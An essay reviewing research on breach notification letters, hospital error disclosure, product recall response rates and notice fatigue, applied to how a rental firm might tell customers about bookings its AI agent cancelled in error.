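Companies reported what had happened more often than when it happened. They listed the types of exposed data in 94% of letters and the cause in 93%, but gave the date of the breach in only 64% and the date they discovered it in 65%. Without those dates, a reader can't work out how long her data was exposed before anyone told her. Of these four items, Maryland required only the types of data, so legal pressure alone can't explain the pattern. Dates can also embarrass a company that took months to notice a breach. An agent's log normally contains the times, so a notice can easily include them.

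Another state's law, California's, seems to have had more influence. Of the 106 letters with headings, 100 followed California's wording and order, from "What Happened" to "For More Information". A template can evidently spread beyond the place that requires it, although this one didn't make the text under the headings easier to read.

The advice was the weakest part of the letters. The median letter recommended 8 protective steps, and one recommended 16. Few companies compared the steps or explained which to take first. A credit freeze, which prevents anyone from opening new credit in the customer's name, is among the most effective steps, but 118 letters (73%) mentioned it only in an appendix. Companies often used lists for the details of each step but rarely for the steps themselves. Of the 124 letters offering free identity protection, only 46 highlighted the deadline for signing up.

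For an agent's error, the list can usually be much shorter. Sending all 400 rental customers the same eight suggestions would make it harder for the 9 who booked another car to find the one explaining how to claim the cost.

### Worse breaches, longer letters

Companies might write less clearly when they have more to hide. Jackson, Vanteeva and Fearon (2019), in *An Investigation of the Impact of Data Breach Severity on the Readability*, tested this with 512 observations from 281 US firms between 2012 and 2015. They scored each breach from 1 to 10, based on the number of records, the kind of data, how the breach happened and what anyone had done with the data. They then tested whether the score predicted features of the notification letter, controlling for the firm's size, age, ownership and history of breaches.

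Letters about more severe breaches were longer and used longer words, more complex phrasing and fewer numerical terms such as dates and sums. The estimates imply that a letter about a breach with a severity score of 8 would be about 26% longer than one about a breach with a score of 3. It would also score about 7 points lower on numerical terms, where the average was 28. Its words would be longer by less than a tenth of a character on average, which no reader would notice. Severity and the firm's characteristics together explained only 3% to 6% of the variation between letters.

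Jackson and colleagues suspect that managers were obscuring bad news, but they accept that they can't rule out the innocent explanation that a serious breach takes longer to explain. The drop in numerical terms fits that explanation less well, because a fuller account would normally include more dates and totals.

They also repeated the analysis on the more serious breaches alone and found no effect of severity. They take this as evidence against the innocent explanation, but it is about equally strong evidence against their own, because managers with the worst news should have the strongest motive to obscure it. The study is a reason to check whether a notice about a serious error has become vague, but it doesn't show that companies make notices vague on purpose.

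### What recipients remember and feel

People who receive breach letters seem fairly forgiving. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a nationally representative US survey by researchers at RAND, a research organisation. It found that 77% of recipients were highly satisfied with the company's response and only 11% had stopped dealing with it. Of those notified, 44% already knew about the breach, usually from the news or a third party. Counting inconvenience, about a third reported no cost from the breach, and the median cost among the rest was $500.

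Respondents were asked what a company could do to satisfy them after a breach. Steps to prevent another breach were chosen by 68%, free credit monitoring or a similar service by 64%, and immediate notice by 63%. They valued all three above money for the inconvenience. Patients in St. Louis and Qom also cared a great deal about prevention, so its importance is one of the more consistent findings across two different kinds of error.

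The results of a Ponemon Institute survey were much bleaker. According to the security news site Dark Reading, more than 70% of people who had received breach letters were dissatisfied with them, 67% wanted more detail and 61% had trouble understanding them. Ponemon produced the report with Experian Data Breach Resolution, which sells help with breach notices and benefits if companies think their letters are bad. That is a reason for caution, though Zou and colleagues, who had no such interest, found similar faults in the letters.

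The satisfaction figures may conflict less than they appear to, because RAND asked about the company's whole response and Ponemon asked about the letter. A customer could welcome a year of free credit monitoring but find the letter confusing. Both surveys also rely on people who remember a letter, so they miss anyone who threw it away unread.

Many Ponemon respondents wanted more detail, but many also couldn't follow the notices they received, so adding paragraphs would probably make things worse. They may have wanted different details, such as whether a thief had their card number, rather than a longer description of the incident.

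Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, asked 413 people for their email addresses and checked them against Have I Been Pwned, a database of known breaches, so that they didn't have to rely on people's memory of letters. They then showed each person up to three breaches that had exposed their data. Of the participants, 73% had been affected by at least one breach, and they hadn't known about 74% of the breaches they saw.

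Some of the companies may never have written to the participants, and some participants may have forgotten or ignored a letter. We can't tell from the study how many fall into each group. Either way, they couldn't protect themselves against a breach they didn't know about.

When they found out, they were slightly or somewhat concerned in 56% of cases and not at all concerned in 19%. Passwords and home addresses worried them more than other data. Only 14% correctly blamed the breached company or the hackers. Others blamed their own email habits or regarded breaches as inevitable. A rental customer who finds a cancellation email might likewise assume she pressed the wrong button. Telling her "You did nothing to cause this" would save her from searching her account for a mistake.

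### Why a wish to be told everything is weak evidence

Almost everyone surveyed in Qom wanted to know what had happened, what caused the error and how the hospital would prevent another. Saying yes to each took no effort, because nobody asked them to read six minutes of text or to choose between a full explanation and a short one. If an operator sent a notice as long as the median breach letter every week, a customer would spend more than five hours a year reading them. People in the medical surveys were thinking about one error at a time, so it would be risky to infer that they would want a notice that long every week.

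The medical cases are also more vivid than most errors by a booking agent. An insulin overdose can kill, and a patient who hears about one can watch for symptoms or choose another hospital. A customer can usually do less about a booking error. People tend to want disclosure more when the stakes are higher. AHRQ's *Most patients want doctors to disclose severe medical errors* describes a study in which 394 emergency patients rated hypothetical errors. The more severe they considered an error, the more likely they were to want to be told, and they wanted disclosure for 98% of the errors they considered severe.

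People often don't act on a breach even when they intend to. When Mayer and colleagues showed participants breaches that had affected them, participants had already changed their passwords, or said they were very likely to, for more than half of the breaches. About six months later, 108 participants answered a follow-up about what they had done. Many hadn't followed through, because they forgot, didn't care enough, thought the effort outweighed the benefit, or felt that nothing they did would help. The most common actions were reviewing financial statements and changing passwords, and the rarest were complaints and lawsuits. These answers are self-reported, and people who had done nothing may have been less inclined to reply, so the true gap between intention and action could be larger. Records of what people do after a notice are a better test.

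However, people can want to know about an error even if they don't plan to do anything about it. The patients in St. Louis wanted an honest account and an apology partly because they took silence to mean that the doctor didn't recognise how upsetting the error was. That has little to do with whether they would have read a written report. Low readership therefore doesn't prove that customers wouldn't mind if an operator kept quiet.

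## Hospital records: what followed when errors were disclosed

Some patients want to hear about every error, but a hospital that admits one may face legal claims it could have avoided by keeping quiet. An operator that writes to 400 customers may likewise worry about 400 refund requests. Some American hospitals have admitted errors as a matter of policy for more than twenty years, and their claims records give some idea of what this costs.

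### How a disclosure programme works

Hospitals call the usual arrangement a *communication-and-resolution programme*. Stanford Health Policy, in *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits*, outlines the general model. With some details from the University of Michigan's version, it works like this:

1. Staff, patients, relatives or lawyers report an injury to the hospital.
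2. The hospital tells the patient that something has gone wrong.
3. It investigates. At Michigan, risk managers with clinical backgrounds collect the facts and talk to the patient as they go.
4. It explains what happened and why, even if nobody made an error.
5. If an error caused the harm, it apologises, offers payment and describes how it will prevent a repeat.
6. If the care was sound, it gives its reasons and doesn't pay. Michigan defends such cases vigorously in court.

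England's duty of candour covers much of this but doesn't require an offer of money.

### Claims at Michigan before and after

Before 2001 the University of Michigan Health System typically passed claims to defence lawyers. In July 2001 it began to admit fault and offer payment whenever its own investigation found an error. The programme was fully in place by February 2003. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007.

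| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Of these, claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Of these, other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that the hospital paid | 50.5% | 42.8% |

An encounter is a hospital discharge or an outpatient visit. The first three rows leave out the phase-in period between July 2001 and February 2003. The fall in lawsuits was statistically significant, but the fall in other claims was not.

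The study had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened at Michigan without the programme. The state had capped some damages in 1994 and made patients give six months' notice before suing, and insurers of Michigan doctors reported fewer claims between 2000 and 2007. A hospital that had changed nothing might also have had better results by 2007.

Two details favour the programme. Michigan's claim rate had been flat for six years and began to fall around the time the programme started. The health system's actuaries had predicted that the rate would stay roughly flat until 2008, and the actual rate was more than 25% below their forecast. But they based the forecast partly on the hospital's own past claims, so it may not have accounted for a decline across the state.

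The last row of the table, which shows that Michigan paid 53.2 claims a year before the programme and 31.7 afterwards, is harder to interpret. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that safety work may have prevented injuries, or that an honest explanation satisfied some patients, but they acknowledge that the figures may raise doubts about whether the hospital disclosed every error. *Resolution Systems May Not Help*, a 2015 letter in the Wall Street Journal, objected that such programmes mainly serve hospitals, and added that Steve Kraman, who founded an earlier programme at a veterans' hospital in Kentucky, had come to think that patients were losing out. The Michigan data can't show whether they were, because they cover what the hospital paid and not what injured patients should have received.

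### Massachusetts and the argument over its figures

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) reports what happened in 989 events that went through the programme. Of these, 91% didn't qualify for payment, so most patients got an explanation and no money. The median payment in the rest was $75,000. Only 5% of all events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit, but these figures don't show how many patients would have claimed if the hospitals had told them nothing.

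A second study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), compared the Massachusetts hospitals with similar ones that had no programme. The researchers reported that some of the hospitals with a programme had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs, and that none had worse trends.

LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, argue that this conclusion rests on a statistical mistake. The 2018 study found a significant change at a hospital with the programme and no significant change at the comparison hospitals, and treated this as evidence that the programme caused the change. The correct test is whether the two changes differ significantly from each other.

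After the programme began at one medical centre, the trend in defence costs changed by −0.131 (standard error 0.056). At the comparison hospitals it changed by −0.058 (standard error 0.030). A change usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the first change is significant and the second narrowly misses. But the difference between them is only −0.073, with a standard error of √(0.056² + 0.030²), or about 0.064, so chance could easily produce it. LeCraw and colleagues tested this difference for six outcomes at the centre, and none showed a significant improvement.

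They also object that the 2018 study looked mainly at trends and passed over a jump in claims and costs when the programme started. They estimate that compensation costs at the centre immediately tripled relative to the comparison hospitals. Some increase is to be expected, because prompt offers bring forward payments that the hospital might otherwise have made years later. But early payment is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since they estimate that costs were still at least doubled four and a half years later.

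The critics, however, worked from published tables because they couldn't get the underlying data. In their 2023 *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz*, Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia, Novack and Mello call the alternative method inappropriate and say it produces inaccurate results. In their *Rejoinder*, the critics welcome the reply's statement that the 2018 study was never meant as a causal analysis.

LeCraw and colleagues don't oppose disclosure, and have worked on a similar programme in Tennessee. According to Patient Safety Solutions, an apology alone resolved 43% of the injuries caused by error there, and new claims fell by about two thirds, though this was also a before-and-after comparison. Given the dispute, the Massachusetts study is weak evidence that disclosure saves money. It is also less reassuring than it first appears that disclosure costs nothing.

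### Why honesty could bring more claims

Disclosure can be expected to increase claims because it reaches people who would otherwise never have known about the error. In *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) simulated the effect on litigation and concluded that predictions of fewer or cheaper claims didn't hold up. They thought it more useful to ask how large the increase would be.

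Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose errors injure 100 patients, only 20 of them realise it, and half of those 20 make a claim. The hospital faces 10 claims. Now suppose it tells all 100 patients, and half of the 10 who would have claimed decide not to because it was honest. That leaves 5 claims, but if 10% of the other 80 patients make one, the total rises to 13. The total falls below 10 only if fewer than 1 in 16 of those 80 patients make a claim.

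Michigan's results don't refute this. The hospital didn't record whether each claim began with a patient or with its own disclosure, so nobody could count the claims that disclosure created. Disclosure may also have prevented more claims than it created. Mello helped write both the simulation and the later Massachusetts studies. The 2017 study's outlook is more optimistic, but only if hospitals keep their promise to offer compensation without waiting for a claim.

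The additional claims cost the hospital money, but they aren't necessarily a bad result. A patient who never learns that an error injured her also loses the chance to be compensated, so a hospital that stays silent to avoid her claim saves money at her expense.

*Breaking the Silence*, a study of Saudi nurses that also reviews earlier work, describes research on Pennsylvania's 2002 disclosure law. The number of claims per 1,000 admissions didn't change, but claims about disclosed errors settled for much more than other claims. Disclosure may not have caused the difference, because hospitals may be more likely to disclose severe injuries, which cost more anyway. *Recognition of medical error* (Miziara and Miziara, 2025) cites what is probably the same research, which covered 15,028 disclosures of serious events and found no associated increase in claims overall.

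### An apology without a remedy

Thirty-nine US states and the District of Columbia have laws that keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested whether the laws had worked.

McMichael and colleagues found that apology laws made little difference for surgeons but increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for other doctors. This fits the idea that an apology can reveal an error. A patient often notices when an operation goes wrong, but she may never learn that a doctor misread a test unless he apologizes. Van Horn's summary in Claims Journal (2019) was that "'Sorry' is not enough" and that people sue for money.

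The study measured the effect of apology laws rather than apologies, which doctors can make or withhold whether or not their state has such a law. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a more favourable result from Ho and Liu, who found that payments were 13% (about $32,000) lower in states with an apology law. Their database contained only claims that ended in a payment, so they couldn't tell whether the laws led more people to sue. But the two studies' findings on the size of payments still seem to conflict.

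The hospital results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish an apology alone from a full programme. An apology can alert a patient that she has a claim without settling it, so she may still need a lawyer. At Michigan, a patient who learned of an error also got an explanation and an offer. Kachalia and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily apply to a hospital that discloses errors but offers nothing. The Tennessee figure suggests that many patients will accept an apology without payment, but those patients also had the results of an investigation and knew that the hospital paid when it thought payment was due.

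A notice that says only "we're sorry our agent cancelled your booking" is more like the apology alone. It tells the 9 rental customers who paid for another car that the firm was at fault, but not how to get their money back.

### Telling thousands of people about a tiny risk

All these studies concern patients who were harmed or at least had a bad outcome. Hospitals face a different problem when one fault exposes thousands of people to a very small risk. Miziara and Miziara distinguish errors that affect one patient from errors that affect many, and give the example of a laboratory that reports wrong results. They recommend first working out whether the wrong result changed a doctor's decision, for example by leading to an unnecessary dose of insulin. That narrows the list to people who could have been harmed, but it doesn't help if the fault exposed everyone equally.

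Suppose a clinic discovers it cleaned its instruments badly for a year. It treated 10,000 patients in that time, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of infection as a result. The expected number of infections is 0.1, so most likely nobody is ill. If the clinic writes to all 10,000 patients and they all take a blood test that gives a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 healthy people, about 10 will be wrongly told they may be infected, so the letters would probably cause more distress than the infections.

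There are still good reasons to send them. The clinic's estimate could be wrong, and if the true risk were 1 in 1,000, about 10 patients would be infected and could get treatment. The clinic also has an interest in finding the risk too small to mention. Patients who later learn about the fault from a newspaper may conclude that the clinic hid other things too. Some people would also want to know about any risk to their bodies, however small.

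Whether to send patients a letter depends largely on what they can usefully do in response. If a reliable test and a good treatment exist, a letter gives them a real choice, and the case for sending it is strong even when the risk is low. If neither exists, a public statement with a phone number would let worried patients ask without alarming the rest, and would leave a record that the clinic hadn't hidden the fault.

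The 280 rental customers who noticed nothing are in a similar but milder position. Each has a small chance of opening the false cancellation email and paying for another car. Unlike the clinic's patients, they can remove the risk entirely by reading one sentence, which is unlikely to frighten anyone.

### Why staff stay silent

A hospital can adopt a disclosure policy and still disclose little, because it relies on the people who made the error to tell the patient. *Improving disclosure of medical error through educational program* (Kim, Myung and colleagues, 2017) cites studies suggesting that patients hear about roughly 30% of errors. *The right to be informed and fear of disclosure* (D'Errico, Pennelli and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of doctors at an Italian cancer centre. All 48 who answered said that as patients they would want to be told about an error, but half had never disclosed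 one to a patient, and another 22% had done so only when the patient asked. The study found that the main obstacles were fear of losing the patient's trust and fear of lawsuits.

Individual staff, as well as hospitals, can worry about money. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 792 nurses at four hospitals in southwestern China for *The Relationship Between Barriers to Medical Error Disclosure and Patient Safety Culture*. The nurses rated barriers to disclosing errors on a scale from 1 to 5. Financial concerns had the highest average, at 3.28, followed by psychological barriers at 3.13, lack of confidence or knowledge at 2.62, and institutional barriers at 2.56.

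The two highest scores are just above the middle of the scale, so most of these nurses didn't see disclosure as hopeless. But they had reason to worry about money. When an error leads to compensation, hospitals typically make the nurse pay part of it, plus a fine, and no insurance covers this. Nurses who thought their hospital was less punitive about errors had somewhat fewer financial worries.

About 70% of the same nurses wanted to take part in disclosing an error they were involved in, and 38% feared being blamed if they weren't in the room. None of the four hospitals had a plan for disclosing errors without being asked.

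Lawsuits may discourage disclosure less than doctors say. Miziara and Miziara cite a survey of 538 people at three American medical schools, in which doctors and trainees with experience of malpractice litigation were no less willing to disclose errors. Other obstacles listed in *Disclosure following a medical error* are shame, inexperience, and uncertainty about whether disclosure is necessary, who should speak and when.

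Kim and colleagues found that medical students and interns felt less obliged to apologise for errors that did less harm. They gave 85 of them in Korea three imaginary errors and asked how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average fell from 5.75 for a fatal injection error to 4.83 for a wrong prescription and 4.46 for a fall that left no visible injury, so even for the fall they still leaned towards apologising on average. But when 16 of the participants practised disclosing an error to an actor, none of them explained how the hospital would prevent a repeat, which is among the things patients most want to hear. Their teachers covered the subject only after the exercise, so the omission may reflect a lack of training.

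Michigan's experience suggests that a disclosure policy doesn't have to frighten staff into hiding errors. Internal incident reports from staff rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Reports were already increasing before the programme started, so it can't account for the whole rise. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020) note in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes* that other organisations have had more trouble than the early adopters in getting such programmes to work.

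### What carries over to agents

Like many patients, the 9 rental customers who booked elsewhere don't know that there was an error. A notice would alert them to a possible claim, the effect Studdert and colleagues predicted for patients. If each had paid $250 for the other car, the firm would owe them at most $2,250. Unless there are false claims, writing to the 280 would add almost nothing to that bill, because they lost no money.

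The savings at Michigan probably don't carry over to reversed AI agent actions. They came mostly from lawsuits, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and few people would sue over a few days' car rental. The study also left out claims that the hospital settled for less than $5,000 with patients who had no lawyer, since these payments served mainly to restore good relations. Those are the claims most like a refund for a rental car, so the Michigan figures can't show whether an honest notice would lead to more or fewer refund requests.

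The value of a remedy is more likely to carry over to the rental firm. It could explain the error and offer to pay for the replacement car in the same email, so that the 9 customers don't have to work out whether they have a claim or whom to ask. Its investigation would also be much simpler than a hospital's. The booking records show whether the agent cancelled a customer's booking, and a receipt shows what she paid for the other car. A hospital may need months to decide whether an error or the illness caused an injury.

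An action log also records the 400 cancellations whether or not anyone wants to report them, while a nurse's mistake may leave no trace unless she mentions it. But somebody still has to read the log and decide to write to the customers. If that person chose the agent or approved its permissions, she may have the same reasons to keep quiet as the nurses did. An operator could give the decision to someone else and avoid punishing employees who report errors.

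The personal bond between doctor and patient may have no equivalent between the rental firm and its customer. A patient may have known her doctor for years and may need him to treat her again, so his apology can repair a relationship that matters to both of them. The rental customer has probably never met anyone at the firm, and an apology emailed to 400 people may mean little to her. She can also change companies more easily than most patients can change doctors. Because she can't ask questions on the spot, as a patient can when a doctor discloses an error in person, the firm should include a phone number that somebody will answer.

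## Recall and breach records: whether people act on a notice

An apology, an offer to pay and a phone number won't help a customer who never reads the email or doesn't get round to replying. Surveys are a poor guide to how many customers will respond, because many people who say they'll act on a notice don't. Product recalls and data breaches provide better evidence, since companies count the products that come back and researchers have recorded when people changed their passwords.

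### How many recalled products come back

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of household goods such as heaters and cots. It judges a recall by its *correction rate*, the share of recalled products that the company has refunded, replaced or repaired. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) include a talk by agency official Carol Cave on 865 cases from fiscal years 2013 to 2016.

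| Products | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| All recalled products, wherever they were | 65% |
| Still with the manufacturer (2016) | about 90% |
| Already with consumers | about 6% |
| With consumers, price under $20 | 4% |
| With consumers, price $10,000 or more | 32% |
| With consumers, recall announced by press release | 6% |
| With consumers, company contacted buyers directly | about 50% |

The 65% looks respectable only because it includes unsold goods. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 700 are in warehouses and shops and 300 are in people's homes. If it retrieves 630 of the 700 and 18 of the 300, its overall rate is about 65%, but 282 homes still have a dangerous heater. An operator could similarly mislead by reporting that it had restored 100% of its bookings, because that figure doesn't measure what its customers now believe.

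### Direct and public notice

CPSC lets a company use a "recall alert" instead of a press release if the company can show it can reach all or virtually all buyers by email, post or phone. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) calls direct notice the most effective kind of recall, mainly because of the gap between 50% and 6%.

Direct notice probably helps a great deal, but the comparison overstates its effect. Nobody assigned companies at random to one method or the other. A company that can contact all its buyers may sell expensive goods, or goods that people bought recently and still use, and those would have higher correction rates anyway. Two of the most successful recalls involved personal emergency transmitters, which people press to call for help. The companies had everyone's contact details, but owners also had an unusually strong reason to respond, because the faulty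 device might not work in an emergency.

Recalls of baby products fall in between. CPSC's *Staff Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(d)* (2016) has data on 21 recalls of products such as cribs and strollers, most of which came with a registration card. On average, buyers returned or repaired 33% of the products. Only 13% of buyers had registered, so most companies also found buyers through their sales and customer-service records. Only 16 of the 37 companies that CPSC surveyed replied, and those with poor results may have been less willing to answer.

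US states register vehicles and their owners, and car makers use these records to mail recall notices, so they rarely have to rely on customers filling in a card. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees car recalls, has estimated that roughly 75% of recalled cars get repaired. That is far above the 6% for household goods, but cars also differ in other ways. They are expensive, their owners seldom throw them away, and a dealer may notice an outstanding recall during a service.

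The rental firm is more like a car maker than a toy maker because it has an email address for each of the 400 customers. But if half of them ignored a direct message, as in CPSC's figures, four or five of the nine who paid for another car would never claim their money back. An operator should put things right without waiting for a reply where it can, but the rental firm can't do that here because it doesn't know who the nine are.

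### What a low rate can mean

A correction rate of 6% doesn't mean that 94% of owners ignored a warning. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who hears about the recall will probably throw the toy away rather than send it back for a replacement. The recall has worked, but CPSC counts the toy as uncorrected. Other owners may have thrown the product away years before the recall, or decided to keep using it, but more carefully.

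At the 2017 workshop, Chuck Samuels, a lawyer, told CPSC that its correction rate used the wrong denominator and should count only products still in use. For example, if a company sold 1,000 toys, 800 were in landfill by the time of the recall, and parents returned 60 of the rest, the correction rate would be 6% of toys sold but 30% of toys still in use. In a separate study of 32 recalls, CPSC staff estimated that about 25% of the people believed to be using the product contacted the company.

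Some errors can overstate how many people acted on a recall. When the remedy is a repair kit, CPSC knows how many people asked for one but not how many fitted it. Nancy Cowles of the campaign group Kids In Danger pointed out that CPSC had analysed only closed cases, and a recall with a poor response tends to stay open longer. The companies supply the numbers, and GAO found that only 61% of them had submitted more than three quarters of their monthly progress reports.

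A correction rate, even if measured perfectly, can't separate owners who never heard of a recall from those who heard and did nothing. Consumer Federation of America (2018) and five other groups suspect, without offering a measurement, that most owners never find out. A company should look for better ways to reach owners who haven't heard, and make the remedy easier or the risk clearer for those who have heard but not acted. Worryingly, recalls in which CPSC staff had found a higher risk had *lower* correction rates than the rest. The talk gave no explanation for this. In three of the 865 cases, somebody died after the announcement.

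An operator could easily misread its own figures in the same way. If 5 of the 400 rental customers reply, the response rate is about 1%, but only 9 of the 400 had anything to claim. The useful figure is the share of those 9 that replied, which the firm can't calculate. It could phone 40 customers who didn't reply and ask whether they had seen the email and whether they had booked another car. The sample would probably include at most one customer with a claim, but it would give a fair idea of how many people had read the email.

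### Breach laws and identity theft

A company that loses someone's data can't get it back, so breaches have no correction rate. Researchers have instead studied whether identity theft falls when a state requires companies to notify people. The best-known estimate, from *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), is that such laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

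Identity theft was rising across the country, so comparing the years before and after a law wouldn't isolate the law's effect. But the states acted at different times. California's law came first, in 2003. Eight states followed in 2005, nineteen in 2006 and another seventeen by the end of 2009, when five still had no law. States that hadn't yet acted can therefore show roughly what would have happened without a law in the states that had.

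*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates how to estimate a notification law's effect by comparing Colorado, which adopted one in 2006, with New Mexico, which didn't. Over the following year, identity theft reports fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If Colorado's reports would otherwise have risen by 4.5, as New Mexico's did, the law prevented 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 reports per 100,000 people.

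Two states prove little, since anything else that happened in Colorado that year would count as an effect of the law. Romanosky and colleagues used all 50 states over 16 half-year periods, which gives 800 observations. In simplified form, they estimated

log(reports) = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error

where *law* is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before that. The state effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Arizona's high rate of identity theft. The period effect absorbs whatever changed everywhere at once. What remains is β, the average change in a state when its own law starts, compared with states whose legal position didn't change at that time.

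The method would mislead if states passed laws because identity theft was getting worse there. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted earlier or faster. A letter may also prompt a victim to report a theft she would otherwise not have reported, which would hide part of any benefit. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and the result held.

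The result is still fragile. According to a post by Romanosky, republished in *Recommended* (Dissent, 2010), a draft of the paper estimated a 5.7% reduction in all reported identity theft (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), while an earlier analysis with fewer years of data found no effect. The size of the reduction is also a little surprising, given that many people ignore the letters. The published paper attributes no more than 35% of known cases to company breaches, so if the laws affect only those cases, they must have prevented at least a sixth of them.

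A notification law can reduce identity theft because people who are notified protect themselves, or because companies improve their security to avoid having to notify customers, and the estimate combines the two effects. Kesari's later study gives some idea of which matters more by comparing individual provisions of the laws. Kesari compared each state with a law to a weighted blend of states without one, chosen to match the state's trend before the law. States' first laws cut identity theft reports by about 5.6%, close to the earlier estimate. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator as well cut them by 9.6%, and setting a fixed deadline cut them by 9.3%. Kesari counts both as ways to help people limit the harm to themselves, and concludes that provisions of this kind have the largest effects. But the method can't show how a provision works, and having to report to a regulator could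 also push a company to improve its security.

Studies of companies disagree about whether breach notification laws reduce breaches. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that the number and size of breaches did not fall after the laws, and neither did later misuse of the data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* also used the staggered dates, but found that companies had significantly fewer breaches and that those subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise. Breaches are hard to count consistently because a law that makes companies report them also makes more of them visible.

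### Who changes a password

Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, observed people's behaviour directly, using data from 249 volunteers whose home computers recorded their browsing, including a scrambled version of each password they typed. The researchers couldn't read the passwords, but they could tell when one changed, how strong it was and how much it resembled the volunteer's other passwords.

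Between 2017 and 2018, 63 of the volunteers had accounts with at least one of nine services that announced a breach, among them Yahoo, Imgur and MyFitnessPal. Most of the 63 did nothing about their passwords:

- 2 changed the password within a month of the announcement.
- 5 had changed it within two months, and 8 (13%) within three.
- 21 (33%) changed it at some point while the study was watching.

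Of the 21 who changed their password, 12 chose one that was no stronger than before. They had an average of 30 other passwords similar to the old one, which an intruder might guess. Fourteen of them changed some of these within a month, but only about four each.

Even 33% may overstate how many people responded to news of a breach. The volunteers changed passwords often, 3,041 times in two years across all their accounts, so a change made six months after a breach could be a coincidence. Counting only the 8 who acted within three months gives a better estimate.

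Bhagavatula and colleagues conclude that breach notices are "failing dramatically". Their data don't quite show this, because the researchers don't know whether the companies had notified the volunteers. Some may have received no notice, or one whose advice was hard to find. A fairer conclusion is that announcing a breach doesn't get most people to change their passwords, however the news reaches them. The volunteers were also mostly students, and people willing to let researchers record their browsing may also be less careful about security.

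People act somewhat more often on a warning tied to the account. Bhagavatula and colleagues cite a test of a tool that alerted people when their login details appeared in a known breach. About 26% of its alerts led to a new password at least as strong as the old one.

Free help doesn't guarantee a response either. After criminals obtained data on 163,000 people from the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of those people accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring, according to figures collected by Romanosky and colleagues. They also cite a government survey in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters.

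Customers could also respond by shopping elsewhere. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores in the weeks around September 2014, when the public learned that thieves had stolen 56 million card numbers from the chain. All the stores were affected at once, so the study could not compare stores affected at different times. Instead, it compares 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with 114 stores farther away, on the theory that angry customers would leave mainly where they had a nearby alternative.

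Hydari and colleagues found no difference in sales, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.09 on the logarithm of sales, so a relative fall of around 15% is compatible with it. The number of visits is more informative and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. They also describe a study of another retailer, where customers of the breached sales channel spent less for a while and partly moved to the company's other channels. These results offer some reassurance to an operator worried that an honest notice will drive customers away, though a breach at a shop differs from an agent cancelling your booking.

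### Notice fatigue: what researchers have measured

A common argument against notifying people of minor errors is that if most people ignore even important notices, sending more might make things worse. Much of the support for this argument is conjecture.

Romanosky and colleagues quote a legal scholar's argument that people may become desensitised if they receive too many breach letters. Their estimates showed a benefit about a year after a law took effect but none after eighteen months, and they suggest that recipients had perhaps stopped paying attention. They had no data on who read the letters. Kesari found that identity theft reports rose by 4.9% in states that made companies notify people even when the companies judged the risk to be low. Trivial notices may have crowded out serious ones, or more letters may have led more victims to file reports, though Kesari thinks the second explanation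 unlikely. Neither study observed individuals getting tired of notices.

The evidence for "recall fatigue" is similarly limited. People at the CPSC workshop suggested distinguishing serious recalls more clearly from minor ones, which would make sense if owners were starting to ignore recalls. But CPSC counts products rather than people, so measuring fatigue would require following the same households through several recalls to see whether they responded less each time.

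Hospitals have better data, because their software records what a clinician does with each alert. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, and doctors are right to dismiss them, so a high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue.

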